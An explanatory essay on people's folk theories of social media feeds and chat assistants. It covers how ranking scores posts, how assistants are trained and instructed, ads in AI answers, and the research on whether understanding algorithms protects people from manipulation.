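# Folk Theories of Algorithms and Whether They Protect People from Manipulation

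## Feeds, chat assistants and the claim that understanding protects

People who use social media and AI assistants rarely know how these systems are engineered, but they come up with informal explanations of what the systems do and why, and use these explanations to decide how to act. Researchers call such non-expert explanations folk theories. Someone who puts a link in a comment rather than in the post, because they believe the platform shows posts containing links to fewer people, is acting on a folk theory, whether or not the belief is true.

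Teachers, regulators and companies often suppose that people who better understand how a system picks what they see, or how it composes its answers, are harder to manipulate. Manipulation here means influence that works by being hidden or by exploiting a weakness in a person's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Steering means pushing a person towards an option that someone else has chosen, whether or not this counts as manipulation. Judging the claim requires a rough idea of how these systems work.

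### How a feed ranks posts

A feed is a list of posts or videos that a ranking algorithm has chosen and ordered for one user. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that the large platforms' algorithms are far more alike than different and have a simple core. A first step cuts everything available down to a few hundred candidate posts. A model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each one. The system uses these estimates to score the candidates, sorts them and makes some late adjustments, such as keeping one prolific poster from filling the screen.

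The algorithm infers interest from engagement signals, which are recorded behaviour such as likes, comments or watch time. Roughly, it bases its estimates on how similar users responded to similar posts. By the essay's rough arithmetic, a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves signals on more than half a million videos. Age, sex and similar details matter mainly for new users, who have no recorded behaviour yet.

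X (2026) has published a version of its own ranking code, which makes the scoring step concrete. Candidates come from accounts the user follows and from a similarity search across the rest of the platform. For each one, a model predicts the chance of a like, a reply, a repost, a block, a report and a number of other actions. The score is then

Score = Σ (weight × P(action)),

where P(action) is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post, and Σ means adding up over all the actions. Likes and reposts have positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

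Suppose a feed scores three candidate posts using three user actions, with weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −20 for pressing "not interested". The weights and the probabilities of each action are invented.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(not interested) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| A stranger's political jibe | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
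| A local news report | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

The jibe scores (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.12) − (20 × 0.02) = 0.85 and goes to the top, although the user is six times likelier to like the photo. Now let the company's engineers halve the weight on replies, from 10 to 5. The jibe falls to 0.25, the photo to 0.38, and the photo leads. The user has done nothing differently. (Real probabilities are much lower than these. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.)

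The score reflects how likely the user is to reply, and people reply to things that annoy them. A user who finds the jibe at the top might instead conclude that the platform favours political jibes. There is some evidence that this matters on a real feed. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values, then compared each person's algorithmic feed with the feed of accounts that person had chosen to follow. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. The study covers what the feed shows and leaves open whether seeing it changes anyone.

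X's real weights have already produced a folk theory of their own. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author traced the code with the help of AI, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. People divided one by the other and announced that a single report cancels 468 likes. The division is correct and the conclusion is wrong, because the formula multiplies each weight by the chance that this particular viewer will report the post. It contains no count of reports already made. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be large to register at all. (They might still hurt a post through moderation or other systems outside the formula.)

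According to the same post, X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, keeps 50 posts out of a few thousand candidates and shows about 35. The system adds ads last and can reorder ordinary posts at that stage so that each ad appears only beside content its buyer would accept. Advertisers' interests therefore affect the order of a feed as well as the slots they pay for.

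A theory can also go out of date because platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out. Twitter had already revised its published file once by the time that essay appeared. Companies also don't always publish the parts that matter. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, judged Twitter's release highly redacted and incomplete. X's release of January 2026 left out the weights, and heise online, in *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, criticized the lack of information about the training data. X published the weights in August, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still have no simple way to confirm that X runs the published code.

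### How companies build and instruct a chat assistant

A chat assistant is a conversational system built on a large language model. Companies first pretrain the model, repeatedly adjusting it to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but is poorly suited to conversation, since it may well follow a question with more questions. Companies then fine-tune the model on example conversations so that it learns to produce one side of an exchange, the part that OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls the assistant.

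In the next stage, people compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and the company trains a second model to predict which answer they would prefer. The company then adjusts the assistant further, using that model's predictions as a reward. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Companies also write down what they want the training to produce. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, noted that OpenAI's first such document acted as guidelines for this stage.

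Preference ratings and likes both record what somebody favoured at the time, which need not be what is true or what serves the user. But an assistant trained on such ratings is harder to interpret than a feed's formula. There is no table of weights where a user could look up why it recommended one hotel over another, and even its developers have only partial control over it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in new situations.

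Other people's interests can also shape an assistant's answers after training. Many assistants run inside another firm's product. That firm, called the operator here and the developer by OpenAI, can place its own instructions ahead of the user's messages, and the assistant generally follows the operator's instructions when the two conflict. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the harmless example of a maths tutor whose operator tells it not to give a ninth-grade pupil the whole answer. A shop could also instruct its assistant to mention the house brand first. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not be aware of such instructions and that users' goals may differ from the operator's.

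OpenAI prohibits the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and it promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The protection is weaker in other companies' products, where explicit instructions can override the default of objectivity. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow its transparency commitments but does not require them to. The user of a shop's chatbot therefore cannot infer much about how it will behave from what the same model does in ChatGPT.

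OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as labelled, visually separate from the answer and without influence on it. OpenAI selects ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants across several turns, and an auction follows. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. Google also runs ads inside its AI-written search answers, according to *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026).

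A ChatGPT user who has learned that "the ad is the box under the answer" has a theory that matches OpenAI's account. The theory fails for Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* and started testing in September. A person who clicks an ad can have a conversation that a business has paid for, so the replies themselves reflect the sponsor's interest.

### The claim in five steps

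"Understanding protects" sounds like one claim, but it needs at least five things to be true.

1. People form a theory of the system.
2. The theory is accurate about the part of the system that influences them.
3. The theory lets them recognise influence while it is happening.
4. Recognition makes them resist, which is to say that the influence moves their beliefs or choices less.
5. The resistance succeeds, and does not cost them good advice.

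Each of the five steps depends on the one before, so modest doubts about each add up. If each step held for 80% of the people for whom the previous one held (an invented figure), all five would hold for 0.8⁵ of people, or about a third. A study that confirms one step, say by showing that a lesson improves people's knowledge of ranking, is therefore only weak evidence that understanding protects people from manipulation.

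The second step requires more than general accuracy. The people who spread the 468-likes rule knew the true weights. Similarly, a person might describe pretraining correctly but never consider that an operator had written instructions for a shop's chatbot, although the steering may come from those instructions. The third step is about timing. Knowing that feeds favour provocation is different from noticing, while looking at a post, that it is on the screen because it provokes.

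The fourth step does not follow from the third either. Someone can see that a recommendation serves a seller and still find it convincing. Explanations may even help the seller. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Netflix and Spotify found that telling users why they were getting a recommendation made it more persuasive. Perhaps the reasons were good and those users were right to be persuaded. That is why the last step mentions good advice and requires discernment, the ability to reject bad influence while still accepting worthwhile help.

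Algorithmic literacy programmes aim to teach people to notice and understand algorithms, judge them and act on that judgement, and they expect people who can do this to run fewer risks. There is less research on what people do with this knowledge, and whether it protects them, than on the knowledge itself. *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024) reviewed 169 works and counted 117 on what people know or believe about algorithms and 40 on what they do. Most described how users cope from day to day without asking whether the coping works.

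Transparency rules that address the public, and not only auditors and researchers, also rely on the idea that understanding helps people resist manipulation, as do voluntary disclosures. OpenAI says it publishes its Model Spec partly because people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does in order to identify and question unfairness. Ad labels apply the same idea on a smaller scale, helping readers recognize an ad but leaving them to resist its influence. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its ads had not affected measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. Those figures would look the same whether people found the ads useful, ignored them, or never thought about who was paying.

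### Wariness without recognition

General wariness might also protect people, even if they don't understand the ranking formula or notice any particular attempt at influence. They might distrust feeds in general, or never buy anything a free assistant suggests. Wariness requires much less of people, and a crude or even false theory could support it. Someone who wrongly believes that an app listens through the phone's microphone may share less with it and click on fewer of its ads.

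Gagrčin and colleagues found negative attitudes toward algorithms throughout the literature, from unease about how they work to outright aversion. They link aversion to avoidance, such as turning off algorithmic features or leaving a platform. But unease can also lead to resignation, and resigned users often go along with recommendations they dislike.

Avoiding an algorithmic feed may not undo the influence it has already had. Nature Asia (2026), summarising an experiment on X published in *Nature*, reports that the algorithmic feed can shape political attitudes, but that moving users from it to a chronological feed had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. The researchers assigned the feeds, so the result shows the effect of switching the algorithm off but does not describe the habits of people wary enough to do so themselves. Still, it suggests that suspicion protects people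 better before they are exposed to the feed than after.

Teaching people how a system works might help them recognize manipulation, or it might only make them warier of advice in general. An experiment can separate these effects by giving people both honest and manipulative advice. If the lesson helps people recognize manipulation, the manipulative advice should become less persuasive while the honest advice stays about as persuasive as before. If it only makes them wary, both should become less persuasive. Researchers who test only manipulative messages cannot distinguish these outcomes, and may mistake general distrust for protection.

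## What a folk theory is and how people form one

The claim that understanding algorithms protects people holds only if people form theories about them. How many people do so depends on what counts as a theory.

Folk theories were studied before social media feeds existed. In a 1986 study, Willett Kempton described two ways people understand a home thermostat. Some think of it as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature. Others think of it as a valve, like a tap, and believe a higher setting makes more heat flow. Someone with the valve theory who comes home to a cold house may turn the dial well past the temperature they want, expecting the room to warm up faster. The switch theory is closer to how a thermostat works, yet people with the valve theory sometimes used less energy, according to Quartz's article *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*.

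### The definition and its rivals

The cognitive scientists Gelman and Legare defined folk theories as intuitive causal theories that people build to explain, interpret and intervene in the world. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, in *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), applied this definition to social media and found it too narrow because it requires people to have worked out a cause. They count any informal, intuitive theory that a person develops to explain the effects of a technology, if it guides how the person reacts and behaves. Under their definition, an opinion about what an algorithm will do to a platform, such as the one in the tweet that gave their paper its title, can be a folk theory even if its holder has no idea how the algorithm works.

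Under the wider definition, almost anyone who has heard of algorithms and dislikes them has a folk theory. This makes it easy to show that people form theories but hard to say whether the theories are any good, because a belief like "algorithms ruin everything" makes no prediction that could fail, unlike "Facebook shows my photos to more people than my links." The stricter sense used here counts only explanations that people act on, which excludes mere dislike but doesn't require a detailed mechanism.

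Algorithm awareness and mental models are related to folk theories but distinct from them. Suppose a woman notices that her brother's posts have vanished from her feed. If she knows that software chooses what she sees, she has algorithm awareness, even if she has no idea how it chooses. If she can predict that commenting on his next few posts will bring him back, she has a mental model, an inner picture of how the system will respond to what she does. Her folk theory might be much looser, such as a belief that Facebook wants people to keep each other busy. That belief could also lead her to comment on his posts, but she couldn't use it to predict how many comments it would take to bring him back.

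DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues make roughly this distinction in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018). They describe a mental model as a functional blueprint and a folk theory as a less formal, less mechanical set of beliefs about a whole system. They also call the two closely related and borrow an interview method from research on mental models, so the difference is one of degree.

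The "algorithmic imaginary" is broader still. Bucher (2016), in *The algorithmic imaginary*, uses the phrase for the ways people think about what algorithms are, what they should be and how they function, and for what this thinking makes possible. Feelings are a large part of it. Bucher searched Twitter for nine months for personal remarks about Facebook's algorithm, wrote to 47 of the people who had made them and interviewed 25 by email. One of them, Jessa, had been sleeping on a leaky air mattress in a sublet apartment when an ad for air mattresses appeared in her feed. The ad unsettled her even though she knew that companies track browsing to target ads.

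Another participant, Lena, had moved from rural Texas to New York, and her feed was full of conservative posts from old classmates. She thought the algorithm ought to know her better, and her irritation seems to have led her to post more about the Democrats. Her explanation that the posts appeared because she had added these people as friends at school is a folk theory. Her annoyance and her beliefs about what the feed should show her are part of the algorithmic imaginary, and annoyance alone could make a person generally wary.

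### Learning that a filter exists

People can explain what appears in a feed without knowing that anything selects it. For *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, using quotas to roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. To test awareness, they asked each participant to imagine that a friend had posted a story visible to all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in the participant's own feed. Judging by their answers to this and similar questions, 25 of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed.

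The researchers then used their tool, FeedVis, to show participants which posts they had been missing. One column listed every post that the participant's friends had made in a period of up to a week, and the column beside it listed only the posts that Facebook had included in the feed. A second view sorted friends by the share of their posts that appeared in the feed. One participant compared the experience to waking up in *The Matrix*.

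The unaware participants thought they had missed posts because they scrolled too fast or logged in too seldom. Seven assumed that certain friends didn't post, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. Some concluded that a friend was deliberately keeping posts from them because the two were not close. These people were using a theory about their friends to explain what the feed had done. The mistake matters because a person who thinks a friend has dropped them may well stop writing to that friend.

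The other 15 had found out about the algorithm in several ways, and some in more than one. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, seven had reasoned that no feed could hold everything their friends posted, and three had heard about it from other people or the news. The aware group used Facebook more actively, opening it about 27 times a day on average, compared with about 7 for the unaware group. Years on Facebook and number of friends made no visible difference. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group were aware, perhaps because Facebook shows page managers how many people each post has reached.

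Eslami and colleagues conclude that people need to engage actively with a filter, not just be exposed to it, to learn that it exists. That is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of 15 people with 25, and awareness could lead to engagement instead. Every aware participant had used settings to adjust the feed, but a person who already suspects a filter has more reason to look for its settings.

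Two to six months later, the researchers emailed everyone, and 30 replied. Of these, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. Twenty-one said they had begun to influence what they saw, for instance by switching to the most recent posts or being choosier about likes. One woman had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. Overall, participants felt more in control. These results are self-reported, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the feeds had changed. It is also unclear whether feeling more in control protects people from manipulation, since it could make them less watchful as easily as more capable.

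Rader and Gray's survey of 464 Facebook users, from the same year, suggests much greater awareness. Bucher reports that 75% of respondents did not think they saw everything their friends posted, and only 8% thought they did. The samples and questions differed. Part of the gap may also arise because people can know they miss posts without knowing that a filter exists. Many of the unaware people in Illinois believed they missed posts but blamed their own scrolling.

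### Ten theories and the hints that prompt them

*First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), a second paper from the same 40-person project, describes the explanations participants gave once they were thinking about the filter. The researchers interviewed people before, during and after they used FeedVis and sorted their explanations into ten folk theories, which Quartz lists with examples.

| Theory | What its holder believes |
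|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more I interact with a friend, the more of that friend's posts I see |
| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| Control panel | My settings, and the posts I hide, shape what appears |
| Format | Text, photos and videos reach audiences of different sizes |
| Original content | A photo I upload travels further than one I reshare |
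| Narcissus | I see more from people who are like me |
| Loud and quiet friends | People who post constantly fill the feed and bury everyone else |
| Fresh blood | New friends get priority |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook perceives everything about me and nobody can know how |
| Randomness | Facebook picks some share of posts by chance |

The theories differ in how much they let a person do. Someone who believes in personal engagement can comment on a cousin's posts and expect to see more of them, while a believer in the Eye of Providence can explain anything that appears but has no way to change it. When asked how they would alter their feeds, participants drew only on the personal engagement and control panel theories, and eight of the 40 couldn't think of any way to do it. By the stricter definition, some of the other theories were barely folk theories, at least for this purpose, because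 nobody used them to decide anything.

The paper's main idea for designers is the "seam", a visible hint about how an automated process works. Most feeds are seamless. Posts arrive in one stream, and nothing marks where one has been left out. FeedVis showed where posts had been left out, and people who saw this quickly developed theories. Ordinary products have a few seams too, such as the reach figures Facebook gives page managers.

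This makes seams promising as a teaching tool, but it also makes the list of theories harder to interpret. One participant said a man might be in the "mostly shown" column because he had recently become a Facebook friend. That column existed only in the laboratory. The participant may have been putting a long-held hunch into words, or he may have made up the theory on the spot because an interviewer asked for an explanation. Interviewing people both before and after they saw the tool helps to separate these cases, but one can't tell from the ten names alone which theories people already held.

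### Theories of an algorithm nobody had used

Studying tweets avoids the problem of interviewers helping people with their answers. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to replace its newest-first timeline with one that an algorithm ordered by relevance. DeVito and colleagues treat the report as a false rumour. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, and the researchers collected 102,827 English-language tweets, excluding retweets. They and their assistants classified 10,050 by hand and trained software on these to classify the rest.

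About 23% of the hand-classified tweets expressed a folk theory, even under the paper's generous definition. The researchers call roughly seven in ten of those theories abstract, meaning that the writer expected the algorithm to do something unspecified, destroy the chronological order, or turn Twitter into Facebook. The rest were operational, meaning that the writer named a basis for the algorithm's choices: popularity, relevance to the user, or whatever Twitter wanted people to see.

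Nobody in this group had used the rumoured timeline, so they had to base their theories on something else, and Facebook was the obvious model. People may well do the same whenever a company launches something unfamiliar.

The researchers also found that people with more specific theories tended to make more specific complaints. Users who expected a popularity contest could say what would be lost, while those who expected only "an algorithm" were more likely just to swear. The researchers suggest that better-developed theories might help people protest in ways a company could act on. The pattern is statistically strong, but partly because the categories overlap. In the hand-classified set, 69% of the theories found in complaints about Twitter's greed were that Twitter would show people what suited Twitter, which is nearly the same idea as the complaint. It is also impossible to tell from a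 tweet containing both a theory and a complaint which came first.

### Where people get their material

For their 2018 paper, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, most of them students, about whichever of Facebook, Instagram or Twitter they posted to most. In each interview, the researchers wrote down on cards every factor the person thought might affect who saw their posts, and asked the person to arrange the cards into a picture of how the platform worked. They then offered extra cards with factors from earlier research and watched what the person did with them.

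Most participants (89%) drew on what they saw on the platform itself. They noticed patterns, such as a brother's Instagram suggestions becoming a mix of cats and wrestling after he liked one post about the wrestler John Cena. They also noticed when posts they might have expected were missing. An exchange student whose friends were mostly in Singapore saw no extra posts from people nearby in the United States, and ruled out location as a factor. Others looked for clues in the design, including one who reasoned that because Facebook had a button for hiding similar content, content must matter to the ranking.

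Half of the participants combined such observations with outside information, mainly from friends, partners and the press. One woman had suspected since her school days that likes and comments affected her feed. She tested this by watching what her own likes did, talked it over with friends, and felt sure when her boyfriend, who had read it in a Reddit post, confirmed it. Her theory had several sources, but it is hard to say how independent they were. A rumour that starts on one forum could easily reach someone by several routes and seem to be confirmed by separate sources.

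People then filled gaps with assumptions about the company's motives. One participant, who cared about having a polished Instagram page, supposed that celebrities and verified accounts rose to the top because they made Instagram money. The participant inferred this from a general idea of what companies want, not from anything on the screen, and combined it with ideas about posting frequency and location to form a larger theory. Most participants held composite theories like this one, unlike the one-line entries in the list of ten.

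Participants who relied only on the platform all had above-average internet skills, while those who relied only on outside information all had below-average skills. The second group often learned of a problem only after it had happened. One participant tagged friends freely on Facebook until a friend phoned to complain and explained the privacy settings.

The interviewers also looked at how firmly people held their theories. They judged 17 of the 28 theories malleable and eight rigid, and could not classify the other three. One person estimated that they understood 10 to 20% of Facebook's feed, yet laid out an elaborate theory and then tripled the number of factors in it when shown the extra cards. Another rejected every new card and trusted personal observation instead. People with rigid theories generally relied on what they had seen for themselves and drew long inferences from it.

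False theories may be hard to correct with a lesson, because the people surest of their views had the least use for outside sources. Most people's views were malleable, but this is less reassuring than it seems. Accepting a card from a researcher in a laboratory is easy and may have little to do with what a person believes a week later.

All but two of the 28 people interviewed described a goal for how they came across to others, such as seeming authentic, looking polished or staying out of arguments, so their theories dealt with who would see their posts. A person can become quite good at working that out without ever asking how the feed affects what they themselves want or believe, which is what matters for manipulation.

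### Revising a theory when the platform changes

A folk theory that works today may stop working without notice. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a woman who is not out to her family but relies on a local LGBTQ+ group on Facebook. She believes that Facebook sends posts to people with matching interests, so she fills her posts with keywords that she expects to keep them from reaching her relatives. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something.

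To study how people cope with such changes, DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ social media users for seven weeks in the summer of 2019. The participants kept journals, drew pictures of how their posts reached people, listed changes they remembered and wrote letters to a chief executive. Each then gave a long interview. DeVito excluded influencers and other professionals, and chose LGBTQ+ users because mistakes about who sees a post can seriously harm them. They may therefore think about algorithms more than most people do.

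All 25 knew that algorithms were at work. DeVito sorted their theorizing into four levels of complexity:

1. Basic awareness: an algorithm does something. (One participant's drawing labelled it "internet magic".)
2. Causal powers: it has a particular effect, such as choosing which posts friends see.
3. Mechanistic fragments: it weighs several factors that the person can name.
4. Mechanistic ordering: those factors work in a certain order or with certain weights, often in the form "if people like this quickly, then it goes to the top".

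People begin to revise a folk theory when they notice that something has changed, and they notice some changes more easily than others. All participants had seen changes to buttons and layouts. All but three had also noticed some change that came from an algorithm, though they often described it without using the word "algorithm" or mistook it for a new feature. Users can usually see a redesign directly, but a new ranking weight leaves only indirect signs, such as fewer comments, which could equally mean that their friends have lost interest.

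People next decide whether adapting to the change is worth the effort. Participants regarded adapting as work, and one would spend no more than an hour on each change. The decision depended largely on what DeVito calls platform spirit, a user's sense of what a platform is and what it is for. If a change seemed to fit that spirit, people generally tried to adapt. If it didn't, those at the two simpler levels tended to leave, or to use the platform less if they could not leave. One participant who had valued Tumblr as a place to explore sexuality quit after it banned nudity. At the two more complex levels, some people also withdrew, while others stayed and tried to outwit the system.

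People who do adapt gather new information, adjust the theory and change what they post. At the simpler levels, this usually meant watching for a while and making small changes to familiar habits. At the more complex levels, it could resemble research. One participant recruited nine friends to test whether different Facebook reactions, such as love or anger, affected how widely a post spread. Each round of posting supplies new evidence, and the process starts again.

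DeVito sees this cycle as a foundation for algorithmic literacy because a person who can revise a theory is better prepared than one who has memorized how a feed worked last year. The argument is sound when people get useful feedback. These users could at least count comments and reactions, but a person whose opinions a feed has slowly shifted gets no comparable signal.

### From mechanisms to motives

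Many people say more about what algorithms do to them than about ranking factors. Ytre-Arne and Moe (2021), in *Folk Theories of Algorithms*, drew five broader theories from the accounts of Norwegian media users. In these theories, algorithms are confining, because they narrow what a person sees; practical, because they sort through too much material; reductive, because they turn a person into a crude type; intangible, because they are hard to grasp; and exploitative, because companies use them to profit from people's data and attention. One person can hold several of these theories at once. They are closer to judgements about algorithms than to explanations of how they work, and only some would help a user predict what their feed will show.

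Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) develop the idea of exploitation in much more detail in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*. In 2024 they ran seven workshops with 21 adults who had diagnosed or self-reported depression, anxiety or PTSD. Participants arranged their experiences with feeds on a shared board by how often each happened and how they felt about it, then designed a platform that would be better for them.

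One common theory was that feeds don't account for emotional weight, so a distressing video can appear between two jokes and ruin someone's day. Another was that feeds expose private information. Participants believed that a feed full of mental health videos would reveal their condition to anyone looking over their shoulder, because everybody knows that recommendations reflect past viewing.

Two more theories were directly about exploitation. One was that companies know their algorithms are addictive and keep them that way for money. The other was that they do this by having the algorithm respond to every interaction with more of the same, whatever the user felt. Participants pointed out that a platform cannot tell whether someone finished a video because they enjoyed it or because it enraged them. They also said that commenting to correct a harmful claim about mental illness might bring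 more such claims into the feed.

These theories come much nearer to manipulation than a belief about photo formats does, and holding them seems to have changed how people responded to influence. Participants found a platform's own "take a break" messages patronizing, and the messages made them angry. When creators gave similar advice, they found it helpful. A theory about the sender's motives had thus led them to reject advice that might have done them good. At the same time, they described being sucked into videos that they believed the feed was using to hold them, and most used these platforms daily. (The workshops had no comparison group, so they can't show whether people without such a theory would have scrolled even more.)

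Milton and colleagues also report that participants often could not connect what they did with what the feed did next, which makes it hard to form a reliable theory. Almost all said that the buttons for showing disinterest had no visible effect, and one had blocked an unwanted source "like seven times". People can conclude that the button is broken, that the company ignores it on purpose, or that the algorithm is testing them, and the feed looks the same in each case. Theories about motives may be common partly because people see so little evidence of how feeds work.

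### How common any theory is

Interviews and workshops are good at finding theories and at showing how a person arrives at one and puts it to use. They are poor at counting them. Even if the 40 people in the FeedVis study had been a random sample, the figure of 62.5% unaware would have a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.625 × 0.375 / 40) ≈ 0.15,

or about 15 percentage points either way. They were not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger. The figure also describes Facebook more than a decade ago, and nobody should quote it as the share of people who are unaware of algorithms now.

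The #RIPTwitter numbers have a different weakness because they are percentages of tweets posted under a protest hashtag, and most people who hold a theory never tweet it. A tweet that doesn't mention a theory is very little evidence that its writer lacks one, especially with a 140-character limit.

Large surveys can include more people, but researchers have to decide what to measure. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) first collected metaphors for Facebook's feed and Twitter from 3,375 participants. A second study, with 1,547 participants, used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items people tend to answer alike, to reduce the metaphors to a smaller set of underlying theories. A third, with 1,597 new participants, repeated the grouping and examined the attitudes behind it.

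The repetition is a strength, since none of the interview studies of feeds described above was repeated on a second sample in this way. Metaphors are also easy to use for someone who has never thought about ranking. But as DeVito notes, they capture feeling more than mechanism. Two people might both compare the feed to a nosy neighbour, one because it seems to know what they bought and the other because it is full of gossip, and they would probably respond differently.

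Surveys that ask directly about mechanisms have the opposite problem. A respondent who agrees that "the algorithm favours popular posts" may have first met the idea in the question. Researchers have not settled how to handle this. *The Algorithm and the User*, the outline of a panel discussion on folk theories, listed both methods and interpretation as open to debate. Researchers could first ask people to explain in their own words why a particular post appeared, and then ask what they would do to see more or fewer posts like it. People who could answer only the first question would have an explanation but would not know how to act on it.

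## Whether a lay theory can be accurate

Almost everyone in the workshops run by Milton and colleagues thought that the buttons for showing disinterest had no effect. This is partly wrong for TikTok. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues found in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (2026) that marking videos "Not Interested" changes the feed, but for many of their test accounts the unwanted topic came back once the marking stopped. The belief is false as a description of the algorithm, but someone who holds it will make a decent guess about what their feed will look like later.

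How accurate a folk theory is depends on whether people want it to predict what the system will do, describe how it works, or identify whose purposes it serves. Someone who believes that TikTok shows more of whatever they watch to the end can predict much of what it will show them without knowing how the ranking works or who profits from it. The belief that TikTok exists to sell advertising is right about a purpose but doesn't help anyone predict the next video.

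Knowing an algorithm's purpose probably matters most for resisting manipulation, since people who manipulate others usually want something from them. But most of the good evidence is about prediction, because researchers can mark a prediction right or wrong.

### A wrong theory that works

The valve theory of the thermostat holds that a higher setting makes more heat flow. It is wrong about how the heating works, because an ordinary home furnace runs at one speed. But Kempton (1986) argued in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* that the theory often leads people to do the right thing.

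Kempton relied mainly on interviews with 12 people in Michigan. Two held the valve theory in full and at least three held part of it. One of them, a well-educated man whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. From these interviews, a study of households in Wales and a survey of students in Massachusetts, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the theory.

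Someone who comes home to a cold house can't heat the air faster by turning the thermostat far up. But when the air reaches its usual temperature, they will still feel cold, because their clothes, their skin, the walls and the furniture are cold. They will be comfortable sooner if they set the dial high for a while and then turn it back down, as someone who holds the valve theory would do.

The valve theory also leads to good decisions at night. A person who thinks of the dial as a valve expects a lower setting to use less fuel. It does, though the actual reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who correctly thought of the thermostat as a switch, argued that reheating the house in the morning would use more fuel than they had saved. His theory of the thermostat was more accurate, but it led him to a worse decision because he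 didn't understand heat loss.

The valve theory has drawbacks too. People who hold it tend to keep adjusting the dial, and they waste fuel if they forget to turn it back down. Kempton also had no way to show that people who held the theory used less energy overall. The interviews came from Michigan, but the thermostat records came from 26 houses in New Jersey, so nobody knew what the New Jersey families believed. In one house, somebody changed the setting nearly every waking hour, which fits the valve theory but, as Kempton admits, would also fit a family quarrelling about the temperature.

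Bill's theory worked because he only needed it to choose a setting and could soon feel whether the room was warm. A thermostat also behaves the same way every winter, and its maker gains nothing if the owner misunderstands it. But feeds change often, and the companies that run them may well gain from users' mistakes.

### When people can predict a ranking

Nobody can hold a modern ranking model in their head, but Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* that people may still be able to predict what one will do. For example, most people could predict how a large language model with hundreds of billions of parameters would sort posts into political and non-political ones, because they would sort them in much the same way.

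The paper's claim is that people can predict an algorithm accurately if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

- It is available, meaning that the idea behind it comes to mind easily. People readily think of likes, which appear on every post, but not of the number of commas.
- It is compact, meaning that people can treat it as one idea. Likes, replies and reposts can merge into "engagement", but likes minus rudeness plus recency cannot merge into anything familiar.
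- It is aligned, meaning that the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. People agree on which of two posts is newer but often disagree on which is funnier.

To test this, the researchers built 25 ranking algorithms that met or failed the conditions in every combination. Some examples:

| The algorithm puts first the posts with | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
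| The most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The most severe toxicity, as scored by a machine-learning model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The most first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes |
| The highest value of likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| The most caring tone, as scored by a model that often gets it wrong | Yes | Yes | No |

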